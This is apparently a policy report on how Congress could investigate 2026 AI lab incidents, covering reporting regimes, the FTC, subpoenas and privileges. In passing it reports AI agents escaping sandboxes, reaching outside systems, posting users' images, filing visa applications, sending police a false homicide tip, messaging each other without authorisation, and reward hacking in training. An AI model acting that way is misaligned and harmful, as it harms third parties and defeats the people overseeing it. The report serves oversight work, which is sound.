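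A review of this kind can show what a nearly finished model is able to do, but it reveals little about what the model did during months of training and testing. OpenAI's prototype would never have come up for review. The review also ends too early to catch some problems. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after deployment.

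The government has leverage over labs even when their cooperation is voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the department did not lift the last restrictions until June 30. In an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators complained that the two sides had negotiated out of public view, and asked which standards, legal authorities and agencies were involved. Labs that saw this happen may well tell officials more than they have to, but neither Congress nor the public would have a record of what they said.

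### The White House notification mandate

The administration first demanded incident reports on October 9, after Anthropic told the government about several incidents the company had discovered in late September. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

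*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement by the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. Under it, all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and this "is not optional".

The statement doesn't define an incident, cite a statute or mention penalties. The leaders pointed instead to a memorandum of understanding that Trump had secured from the labs. This is apparently the late September accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A lab that kept quiet about an incident would therefore be breaking a promise to the president, and a court could probably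 do little about it.

The task force is still working out the practical details. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has until about February 12 to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build the system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). According to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, the NSA and two civilian agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, which are also voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

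By mid-November the tone had apparently softened. The task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is a news item on a software vendor's website, so it deserves some caution. The idea is reasonable, and GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for candid, early reports. But encouraging voluntary reports is odd when the duty was supposed to be compulsory, and it suggests that officials doubted the October statement would be enough. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as the ones who decide how, when and what to report.

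### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any other federal body in compelling the labs to answer. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its form of subpoena. Axios reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency planned to take testimony from executives. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concern possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It can ask a federal court to enforce a demand, so it may obtain material that no other outsider has seen.

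But consumer protection is a narrow basis for investigating a research laboratory. The FTC's main statute allows it to act against deceptive business practices, which involve a misleading statement or omission that matters to customers, and unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Some events of 2026 fit these tests. For example, OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and a company that promises customers a safeguard it doesn't apply has misled them.

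Much internal work doesn't involve customers. When an unreleased model escapes its sandbox, or managers restart a test after staff have seen agents misbehave, there may be no advertisement to check and no injured consumer. The FTC can still ask about such events if the answers are relevant to a possible violation of consumer protection law. A company can contest questions that aren't, and the agency has no general authority to judge whether a training run was prudent.

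The FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential, and if it settles a case, little of the evidence may become public. Its statute allows it to give the material to a congressional committee, which could save an inquiry months of work. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. If the task force wants agencies to be lenient with companies that report, Ferguson has to reconcile that with an open investigation of two of them.

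Criminal investigators can also compel evidence, but the Justice Department has limited its own role. In guidance issued on December 3, it said it would prosecute misconduct involving AI but would not be a "general regulator" of the technology's development (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is difficult to show when nobody told the model to break in.

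### What is missing

Together these sources leave large parts of a lab's work unreported, the largest being internal deployment. The only regular reports on internal deployment to any American government are California's confidential summaries, which the companies write. No American rule requires a lab to tell anyone how many agents it is running, which systems they can reach or how much of its research the agents do.

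The pace of change makes this worse. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, quotes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model used in its own development. In the announcement, many of the company's researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier. If work inside a lab changes that fast, a summary filed every three months can be out of date by the time an official reads it.

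Models that a lab never releases are subject to even fewer checks. They don't go through the federal pre-release review, and the EU's research exemption may cover them. California's rules apply to them only when internal use poses a catastrophic risk or an incident is serious enough.

Near misses mostly go unreported as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have led to real-world harm but did not, and says that by July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in late May, about six weeks before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A duty to report near misses might have alerted a regulator in time. But a rule that covered every attempted escape would produce thousands of reports of little value, which could swamp the regulator. GovAI wants mandatory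 reporting to include near misses, with independent investigations only of those that are sufficiently serious.

Labs don't have to report their training decisions either. Anthropic discarded three days of training after signs of reward hacking, and this became public because Anthropic wrote about it. Another lab could have kept that training and told nobody. GovAI recommends extending the reporting rules to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and specifying which data developers must preserve. The loss of the agents' first message board at OpenAI is an obvious argument for the second recommendation.

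Even complete incident reports would not allow a regulator to compare labs. Freedman and Hadfield are right that outsiders cannot tell a company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones, though both support a bill to license independent verifiers and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea. A state incident report describes one event and does not have to include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. A lab that looks hard for incidents will also report more of them than one that doesn't look.

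Freedman and Hadfield also wrote in August that no independent institution would have discovered the breaches if the companies had kept silent. But from September, volunteers and the evaluator Transluce found a good deal of activity on their own, though only where agents had left traces on public websites. Open-weight models raise a separate problem, because the people who run them don't have to tell the developer anything. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents. They cite a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) that adapted as it spread.

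### Four separate obstacles

Different obstacles account for these gaps, and removing one would leave the others in place.

The most obvious limit on what governments can find out is that developers have no legal duty to submit to review. Hogue-Spears writes in SecureWorld that the United States has a voluntary review because no statute authorises a mandatory one. More money or better staff cannot make up for an agency's lack of authority. It needs a new law, or an investigator with a subpoena.

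An agency also needs people who can understand what a lab sends. ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff. California's reports go to an office that handles emergencies, and New York's will go to a department that usually deals with banks and insurers. At a Senate hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argued that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts who could help test models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). They would be valuable for judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several weeks takes different skills, and most people who have them work for the labs.

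Access that depends on consent is fragile, even when the law doesn't address it and the staff are good. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, says voluntary exchanges with government may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the labs have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, but the details of how they use this agreement are unclear. A testing body that can lose its access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that provides it.

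Finally, companies write many of the definitions that decide whether they have complied. California's law requires a lab to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to the lab. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own framework. Hyperdimensional took no side but noted that no trusted institution existed to settle the dispute. Early drafts of both state laws required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The essay's author advises organisations that work on private verification and so has an interest in the remedy, but the problem is real, because an official who receives a framework full of ambiguous terms can't easily tell whether a lab has violated it or just interpreted it generously.

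The table sets out what each source reveals and to whom.

| Source | What it reveals | Who receives it | How soon | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
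| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents; who owns the company | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, before the final amendment |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; technical documentation; answers to the Commission's questions | European Commission | Without undue delay for incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
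| CAISI agreements | How major new models perform in tests | CAISI | Before and after release | None known |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability of models close to launch | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| White House notification mandate | Incidents, without a definition | The government, those affected and the public | "Immediately" | None stated |
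| FTC demands | Documents on incidents, privacy and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC | By the date in each demand | Enforcement in federal court |

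## Choosing the investigating body and using its powers

A congressional committee can overcome the most basic of these obstacles, the lack of legal authority, because it can compel a private company to produce records and its employees to testify. The Constitution doesn't mention this power, but the Supreme Court regards it as implied in the power to legislate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The House used it as early as 1792, when it appointed a special committee to investigate the disastrous defeat of General Arthur St. Clair's army in the Northwest Territory.

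Congress can now choose among four kinds of body. In practice, they differ mainly in who controls the subpoenas and how soon the work can start.

### Four forms of inquiry

Standing committees, the permanent committees that handle legislation on a subject, and their subcommittees already have most of the powers an inquiry needs. The majority party supplies the chair and most of the members. The vast majority of House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Senate committees generally require the ranking member's consent. The Congressional Research Service names only two exceptions, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

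A standing committee can compel evidence only on the subjects its chamber has assigned to it, and frontier AI falls under several committees. In the House, the Science Committee oversees the Commerce Department's standards work, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, and Homeland Security handles cybersecurity. A single committee investigating a breach could have trouble following the evidence into other areas, such as a company's dealings with the Pentagon.

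A select committee avoids much of this problem because the House or Senate writes its mandate for one investigation. The chamber can also give it powers that standing committees often lack, such as the power to seek help from abroad. That would be useful because one of the affected websites was German and a British institute holds some of the best evidence. But a select committee has to hire staff or borrow them from agencies, and it rarely lasts beyond the end of a Congress.

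An independent commission takes longest to set up because Congress has to pass a law and party leaders then have to choose the members. In *Designing Congressional Commissions*, a guide for lawmakers, Straus (2022) warns that appointments, hiring and finding offices may take six months or more. Of the 168 commissions he counted between 1989 and 2020, only 12 could issue subpoenas. One reason he suggests is that lawmakers worry that private citizens on a commission will misuse the power because they don't face election. Congress has sometimes granted subpoena power with restrictions. The gambling commission of 1996 could subpoena documents but not testimony, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission needed the agreement of at least one minority-appointed member to issue a subpoena.

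In a joint inquiry, several committees share the work and each keeps its own powers. Three House committees arranged their interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang this way. Together the committees can cover more subjects than any could alone, but their chairs have to agree on whom to call and who asks the questions. A later, longer inquiry can also build on a joint one. The House and Senate intelligence committees examined the September 11 attacks together in 2002, and the 9/11 Commission thanked them in its *Preface* for helping it get started.

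| Form | Who appoints it | Who can issue subpoenas | Staff | Usual duration | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee or subcommittee | The chamber, from party lists | House: usually the chair alone. Senate: usually the chair with the ranking member's consent | Permanent, with separate majority and minority teams | Up to the end of a Congress, renewable | The majority sets the agenda and writes the report |
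| Select committee | House: normally the Speaker. Senate: normally party leaders | Whoever the resolution names | Newly hired or on loan | Six months to the end of a Congress | The majority usually dominates, but the resolution can share power |
| Independent commission | Mostly congressional leaders of both parties, sometimes also the president | Nobody, unless the law grants the power | Newly hired or on loan | From under six months to three years or more | Often close to even, so it can deadlock |
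| Joint inquiry | Nobody new; the committees keep their members | Each committee under its own rules | Pooled from the committees | As long as the committees agree, within one Congress | Depends on the chairs, who may belong to different parties if the chambers do |

A commission has the best chance of producing findings that both parties accept, but it might never be created. Partisan disagreement held up a proposed commission on the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, as Andy Wright noted in introducing a comparison of six earlier commissions. Senate Republicans then blocked the bill, and the House set up a select committee instead. A bill to create a frontier AI commission would need President Trump's signature while his administration is running its own task force with the labs.

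### What earlier investigations took

The table lists four of the best-known inquiries of the past 25 years alongside a Senate investigation of the financial crisis. The units differ because some bodies counted pages and others counted documents.

| Investigation | Length | Records | Interviews | Public hearings | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | 21 months, from November 2002 to August 2004 | Over 2.5 million pages | Over 1,200 people | 19 days, 160 witnesses | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, December 2004 |
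| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | 20 months, from May 2009 to January 2011 | Millions of pages | Over 700 people | 19 days | None; the main reform passed before the report |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, financial crisis | Over two years | Over 50 million pages | 150 | Four | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010, passed after the hearings but before the report |
| House Transportation Committee, Boeing 737 MAX | 18 months, from March 2019 to September 2020 | About 600,000 pages | Two dozen official interviews | Five | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 2020 |
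| House antitrust subcommittee, digital markets | 16 months, from June 2019 to October 2020 | About 1.3 million documents | Over 240 people | Seven | Two narrow measures, December 2022 |

All five took well over a year, so an inquiry that starts in early 2027 could report in the second half of 2028 if nothing delays it. The next Congress ends on January 3, 2029.

The 9/11 Commission's five Republicans and five Democrats agreed on the whole report. They wrote that their aim had "not been to assign individual blame", which probably helped them agree. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence, one of their main recommendations, within five months of the report. Avoiding individual blame would suit an inquiry into how labs supervise their models, but it would disappoint members of Congress who want to know whether OpenAI was negligent.

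The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also had ten members, but Democratic leaders chose six of them, and all four Republican appointees dissented from the report. Congress had given it 22 topics to investigate. According to the St. Louis Fed, which archives the commission's work, the members took office on July 15, 2009, eight weeks after the president signed the law. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main overhaul of financial regulation, passed a year later, while the commission was still collecting evidence. Even so, the commission left a detailed public record and referred possible crimes to the authorities. According to its *Work of the Commission*, it issued some subpoenas, but companies and individuals cooperated voluntarily in the vast majority of cases. They might have been less helpful if the commission had lacked the power to compel them.

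The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a small Senate subcommittee, examined the same crisis and issued a 750-page report with joint findings by Democrats and Republicans. Bean (2016), who worked there for 15 years, calls the inquiry the longest and toughest of those years. The subcommittee held its four hearings in April 2010, while the Senate was debating Dodd-Frank, so it could influence the law a year before publishing its report. An AI inquiry could do the same by holding early hearings on incident reporting and leaving harder subjects for later.

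Boeing's case is the closest to a frontier lab's. Investigators had to understand a complicated technical system, most of the evidence belonged to one company, and the regulator had delegated much of its work to that company. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They sent 23 letters, including 12 records requests, and interviewed managers who had run the 737 MAX programme. Employees also contacted the committee through a whistleblower link on its website, according to the committee's announcement of the report (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

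Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. Labs may well make the same argument about the 2026 breaches, so an inquiry should be ready to ask what their compliance proves. The two crashes killed 346 people, and Congress changed the law with bipartisan support three months after the report. The AI incidents have killed nobody, so the political pressure is likely to be weaker.

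The House antitrust investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google is a warning that strong evidence may not be enough to pass major legislation. A subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee spent 16 months on the investigation, questioned the companies' chief executives in public and published some damaging internal emails. Its Democratic staff recommended a far-reaching revision of antitrust law. The most important bills that followed, including one to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Congress passed only measures that raised filing fees for large mergers and let state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. The companies lobbied hard against the other bills, and the majority changed before supporters could pass them.

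On this record, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looks like the best place to begin a frontier AI inquiry. Its chair can issue subpoenas alone, its staff can take depositions, and it has handled far more documents than an investigation of AI labs is likely to produce. A House committee could start as quickly and with support from more members, but its ability to enforce subpoenas in court would be less certain. Either could later give its evidence to a commission.

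### Stating a purpose and staying within it

Before it demands evidence, a committee should write down what legislation it is considering and which chamber rule gives it jurisdiction over the subject. Courts seldom strike down an investigation for lack of a legislative purpose, but the written statement matters if a witness refuses to answer.

The leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), began when a Senate committee examined why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people after the Teapot Dome oil scandal. Daugherty's brother Mally, a private citizen, ignored the committee's subpoenas, and the Senate's officers arrested him. A federal district court freed him because it concluded that the Senate was really trying to put the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that Congress needs the power to compel evidence in order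 to legislate, and that a court should presume a legitimate purpose when Congress could pass a law on the subject.

The presumption arose in an investigation of a government department, so a private company might ask a court to look more closely. It could cite *Kilbourn v. Thompson*, decided around 1880, in which the court held that the House could not investigate a failed private property venture. Later justices called that reasoning "severely discredited", according to the Congressional Research Service, and limited the ruling to private affairs on which Congress could not validly legislate. Congress plainly could legislate on how labs test AI agents, and members have already introduced bills.

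*Watkins v. United States* (1957) sets the main limits. John Watkins, a union organiser, had told a House committee about his own dealings with communists but refused to identify people he believed had left the movement. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because witnesses who risk prosecution must first know the "question under inquiry" clearly enough to judge whether what they are asked is relevant to it. It also said that Congress is not a law enforcement agency and has no power to expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure.

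Some of the summer's requests would therefore need rewording. Casar's letters to the companies called for an investigation of their culpability. A committee could more easily defend an inquiry into how the breaches happened and whether the law should require better controls, even though the answers might show that somebody was to blame. The chair should repeat that purpose at the start of each hearing and deposition, and explain the relevance of any question a witness objects to.

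A committee's jurisdiction can cause more trouble than its purpose. In *United States v. Rumely*, the House had authorised a committee to investigate lobbying. The Supreme Court read "lobbying" to mean direct approaches to Congress and overturned the conviction of a man who had tried only to influence public opinion. Hawley opened his investigation from a subcommittee on disaster management. A company could argue that this subject doesn't cover a breach in which nobody was hurt, let alone the internal treatment of researchers. Courts also hold committees to their own procedures. In *Gojack v. United States*, the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the committee had never taken the vote its rules required for a major investigation.

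### Preservation and voluntary requests

The committee should then send a preservation request, a letter telling a company to keep records it might otherwise delete. It should do this before negotiating over what the company will hand over. AI agents produce an enormous volume of logs, and a company can erase some of them by accident, as OpenAI did. The letter should name the kinds of record it covers, including reasoning traces, staff chats set to delete automatically, and saved copies of the models, which are needed to rerun tests.

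A preservation request isn't an order, and its force comes mainly from a federal law against obstructing a congressional inquiry, which covers anyone who "corruptly" destroys or conceals documents. A company that deletes files after receiving such a request will struggle to claim it didn't know they mattered. However, the law applies to an inquiry that is under way, so records may have less protection before a committee opens one. The FTC's pending demands probably protect some records at OpenAI and Anthropic in the meantime, because destroying evidence in a federal agency's proceeding is also a crime, but they don't protect records at Meta, Google or the contractor Irregular.

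Most committees request information before they compel it. According to the Congressional Research Service, most congressional investigation is done through briefings, informal conversations and voluntary production of records, and these are usually faster than compulsion. The committee should set a deadline and specify which records it wants first, because a company could send 100,000 pages of policy documents and still withhold the few hundred that matter.

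Lying to a committee in an investigation is a crime even when the witness isn't under oath, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The law refers to investigations under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so it may not cover a company's reply to members who write on their own, as Casar did. This is one reason for a committee to ask his best questions again instead of relying on the answers he received.

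### Subpoenas and depositions

If a company refuses, delays or sends too little, the committee can issue a subpoena. The recipient must comply unless it has valid grounds to refuse.

A company that objects to a congressional subpoena usually can't ask a court to block it before deciding whether to comply. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses for soldiers and supported newspapers critical of the Vietnam War, and the group sued to stop the subpoena. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work, barred the suit against the senators and their staff. The Court also accepted that investigators will go up some "blind alleys" and don't have to predict what they will find.

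A lab that objects to a subpoena must therefore refuse, wait for Congress to act, and then defend itself. Courts have been more willing to hear early challenges when a committee demands one party's records from another. Because the owner of the records didn't receive the subpoena, it can't protect them by refusing to comply, so it may sue the holder. A committee that asks a cloud provider or Irregular for a lab's logs might get them from a company with less reason to resist, but it might also enable the lab to bring an early court challenge. It is safer to subpoena the lab as well.

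A deposition is private questioning under oath, usually by the committee's lawyers. Staff can question engineers for hours about details that would be impractical to cover in a hearing, where each member has five minutes. House rules give both parties equal time and allow the witness a personal lawyer. The House's standing rules let only the Oversight Committee take depositions. In the Congress that is now ending, the House extended this power by resolution to every standing committee except Rules, and the new House will have to renew that extension. Senate committees that appear to have deposition power include Commerce, Homeland Security, and Homeland Security's investigations subcommittee.

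A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important can be prosecuted for perjury if the committee has followed its procedures. At a hearing, enough members must be in the room when the witness makes the false statement, normally two in the House and one in the Senate. If only staff are present, the witness cannot be charged with perjury unless the committee has deposition authority and has formally used it. Staff should therefore record who is in the room throughout.

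### Contempt and the courts

When a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to hold the witness in contempt and ask the full chamber to agree. If it does, the presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. Defiance is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison.

A contempt conviction punishes the witness but doesn't necessarily produce the documents. The Justice Department also claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and it has prosecuted some witnesses and ignored other referrals. If a Democratic House referred a lab's chief executive for contempt in 2027, prosecution would depend on an administration that has made the labs its partners.

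The alternative is a civil lawsuit, in which a judge can order the company to hand over the records and punish it for contempt of court if it still refuses. The two chambers stand in different positions here:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No specific statute; courts have accepted some suits | A statute gives the federal district court in Washington jurisdiction |
| Who authorises a suit | The full House, or a leadership group of five that acts for it | The full Senate, by resolution |
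| Main uncertainty | Whether the House has a right to sue without a statute | Mainly suits against executive officials who claim a governmental privilege |

The dispute over Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, shows how hard it can be for the House to enforce a subpoena in court. The Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him in April 2019. The full appeals court in Washington held that the House had standing to sue, but a panel of the same court then ruled that it could not do so because Congress had authorized only the Senate to bring such suits. McGahn agreed to a private interview before the full court could review the panel's ruling, and the court then withdrew that ruling. The interview took place more than two years after the subpoena. A private company would have a weaker case than a presidential adviser, but it could also argue that no statute authorizes the House to sue.

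The Senate has had more success enforcing subpoenas in court. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, about how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue him, and in August 2016 a judge ordered him to comply. The judge refused to use the senators' public statements to assess their motives. An appeals court later set the order aside because the dispute had ended, but by then the subcommittee had received its documents and published its report. Ten months is still a large part of a two-year Congress, and a Senate resolution without broad support could face long delays. According to *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from Co-Equal, which advises congressional staff, both chambers rarely sue, in part because of such delays.

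Each chamber also has the power to arrest and hold a witness itself. Neither has used it since the 1930s, and neither seems likely to use it against an AI executive such as Sam Altman. Most disputes end in a bargain over which records the committee sees and where.

### What a company can refuse

The Bill of Rights applies in congressional investigations, so witnesses can invoke the Fifth Amendment to refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, even if they deny any wrongdoing. The protection belongs to individuals, so OpenAI or Anthropic can't use it to withhold company records. An engineer who authorised a test might use it to avoid questions about a computer break-in, because unauthorised access can be a crime.

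A committee can overcome this refusal with a court order that gives the witness immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the testimony or anything derived from it against the witness. Two-thirds of the committee must approve the request, and the committee must give the attorney general at least ten days' notice. The committee should consider this step carefully, because immunity makes a later prosecution much harder.

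Companies can object under the Fourth Amendment that a subpoena is unreasonably broad, but the Supreme Court has allowed very broad ones. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) it upheld a demand for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on certain subjects, reasoning that investigators couldn't know in advance which papers existed. Under the First Amendment, courts must balance the committee's need for information against the witness's interests, and the Supreme Court has never used the amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena. First Amendment objections can still sway members of Congress. In 1971 the House declined to hold the president of CBS in contempt after he refused to hand over unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon.

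The most serious dispute is over attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. Committees have long maintained that this privilege, because judges created it, cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Co-Equal's *Precedent Regarding Claims of Attorney-Client Privilege in Congressional Investigations* (2019) gives the traditional position that a committee may accept or reject such a claim. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), however, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that recipients of congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep common-law privileges. Donald Trump had not relied on attorney-client privilege in that case, and the law review article *House Rules* (2022) calls the remark surprising. The remark didn't decide the case and doesn't bind lower courts, but a company could use it to begin a long lawsuit.

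In August 2026 the law firm King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* told clients that congressional committees typically still claim sole discretion over whether to accept claims of attorney-client privilege. Committees consider how relevant the material is, whether they can get it elsewhere and how cooperative the witness has been. A frontier lab is likely to claim the privilege over its internal reviews of an incident, especially if lawyers directed them. The privilege covers legal advice, not the underlying facts, so the lab would have a poor argument for withholding the logs. A committee can often avoid the dispute by asking for the raw records and interviewing the engineers.

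Trade secrets are a weak ground for refusal. The Trade Secrets Act, which companies sometimes cite, restricts the disclosure of confidential business information by federal officers and employees, and the Congressional Research Service found nothing in its history to suggest that Congress meant it to apply to itself. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure doesn't entitle anyone to withhold documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee isn't publishing them. A lab's legitimate interest in keeping model weights and training methods from competitors is a reason to negotiate how the committee handles them. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* mentions private review by the committee as one possible compromise.

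Non-disclosure agreements are weaker still, since two private parties can't sign away a third party's legal right to evidence, but they can discourage people from coming forward. A former employee who talks to staff voluntarily might be sued for breaking the agreement, while one who answers a subpoena has a strong defence. Committees therefore sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to a witness who wants to help but needs legal protection. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who saw OpenAI's records under terms the company set, would be obvious candidates, as would the three researchers OpenAI fired.

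Government records raise different problems. The administration could claim that CAISI's internal discussions are privileged because officials need to debate options in private. That claim covers opinions and drafts written before a decision, but the agency must separate out the facts, which should include test scores. Classification alone is probably not a legal reason to withhold the NSA's results from Congress, although staff would need security clearances to read them.

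### What happens on January 3, 2027

The House is legally a new body in every Congress, so when the old Congress ends at noon on January 3, its committees lose their authority and their subpoenas expire. In 2008, in a dispute over former White House counsel Harriet Miers, the appeals court in Washington declined to speed up its decision partly because the subpoenas were about to expire. A new committee can reissue a subpoena, as the Oversight Committee did in 2021 when it renewed its demand for Trump's financial records.

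Voluntary requests have no legal force that could expire, but they may lose their sponsor. The House Oversight Committee's May letter about conflicts of interest at OpenAI will be pursued only if the new Democratic chair wants the answers. Casar's and Lofgren's letters will be easier to revive, because members of the new majority can resend them with a committee's authority. The committees also keep the records they have already received, so the new chairs can start with those.

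The House will probably need several weeks before it can compel testimony or documents. Members have to adopt rules, fill the committees and restore the power to take depositions, and each committee then has to adopt its own rules on subpoenas. The incoming chairs can draft the preservation letters in December and send them on the first day of the new Congress.

The Senate is a continuing body because only about a third of its seats are up for election at a time. In *McGrain*, the Supreme Court held that the case against Mally Daugherty had survived the end of the Congress in which the Senate ordered his arrest. The statute on Senate lawsuits also lets a case continue into the next Congress if the committee tells the court that it still wants the evidence. A Senate subpoena is therefore in a much stronger position than a House subpoena when a new Congress begins on January 3, although a new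 chair can withdraw it.

Hawley has little that needs this protection, because there is no public sign that he followed his September letter with a subpoena. His subcommittee, part of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, isn't one of the two Senate bodies whose chairs can issue subpoenas alone. To issue one, he would probably have needed the consent of the subcommittee's senior Democrat or the help of the full committee's chair.

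The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, part of the same full committee, could take over his investigation in January. Blumenthal has been its senior Democrat in this Congress. If he becomes its chair, he could ask OpenAI his own questions and Hawley's again, this time with the power to compel answers.

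## Questions that establish what happened in an incident

A committee chair could reuse the 63 numbered questions that Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal asked in their 2026 letters. Many overlap, and some call for opinions or promises. Most of the questions about the incidents are meant to establish one of nine facts, and for each fact there is a record that would settle it or come close.

| Fact | Casar to OpenAI | Casar to Anthropic | Blumenthal to OpenAI | Record that would settle it |
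|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 1 | 1 | — | Activity logs and network logs |
| Models involved | 2, 3, 14, 20 | 2, 11 | — | The settings of each run, including the exact copy of the model |
| Detection | 1e, 5 | 1c, 3, 6 | 2, 6 | Alerts, and the staff messages that followed them |
| Monitoring | 8 | 5, 6a, 8 | 4 | Monitor settings, and a replay of the run through the monitor |
| Apparent aim | 12, 15 | 9, 15, 16 | — | Task instructions, scoring rules, reasoning traces and reruns |
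| Warnings received | 6, 9, 10 | 4 | — | Internal messages and reports of earlier incidents |
| Harm to others | 1h, 16 | 1f, 12 | — | The victims' logs, and a list of the data and passwords taken |
| Disclosure | 1g, 13a, 21 | 1e, 10a, 14 | 6 | Copies of each notice, with dates |
| Other unreported cases | 4, 13, 17, 18 | 10, 13 | 1, 2 | The method and full results of each search |

Hawley asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, CyberScoop reports, so his request bears on all nine.

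### True answers that leave the fact unknown

A company's timeline depends on what it counts as the incident. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as the events of July 7 to 13. The full report under the same title, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. This difference probably explains why Casar and Blumenthal described the investigators' access differently. OpenAI's August account starts on May 12. Because a company could truthfully give any of these start dates, a committee should ask for separate times for the first unauthorised message between agents, the first connection to the internet, the first entry into an outside system and the last action there.

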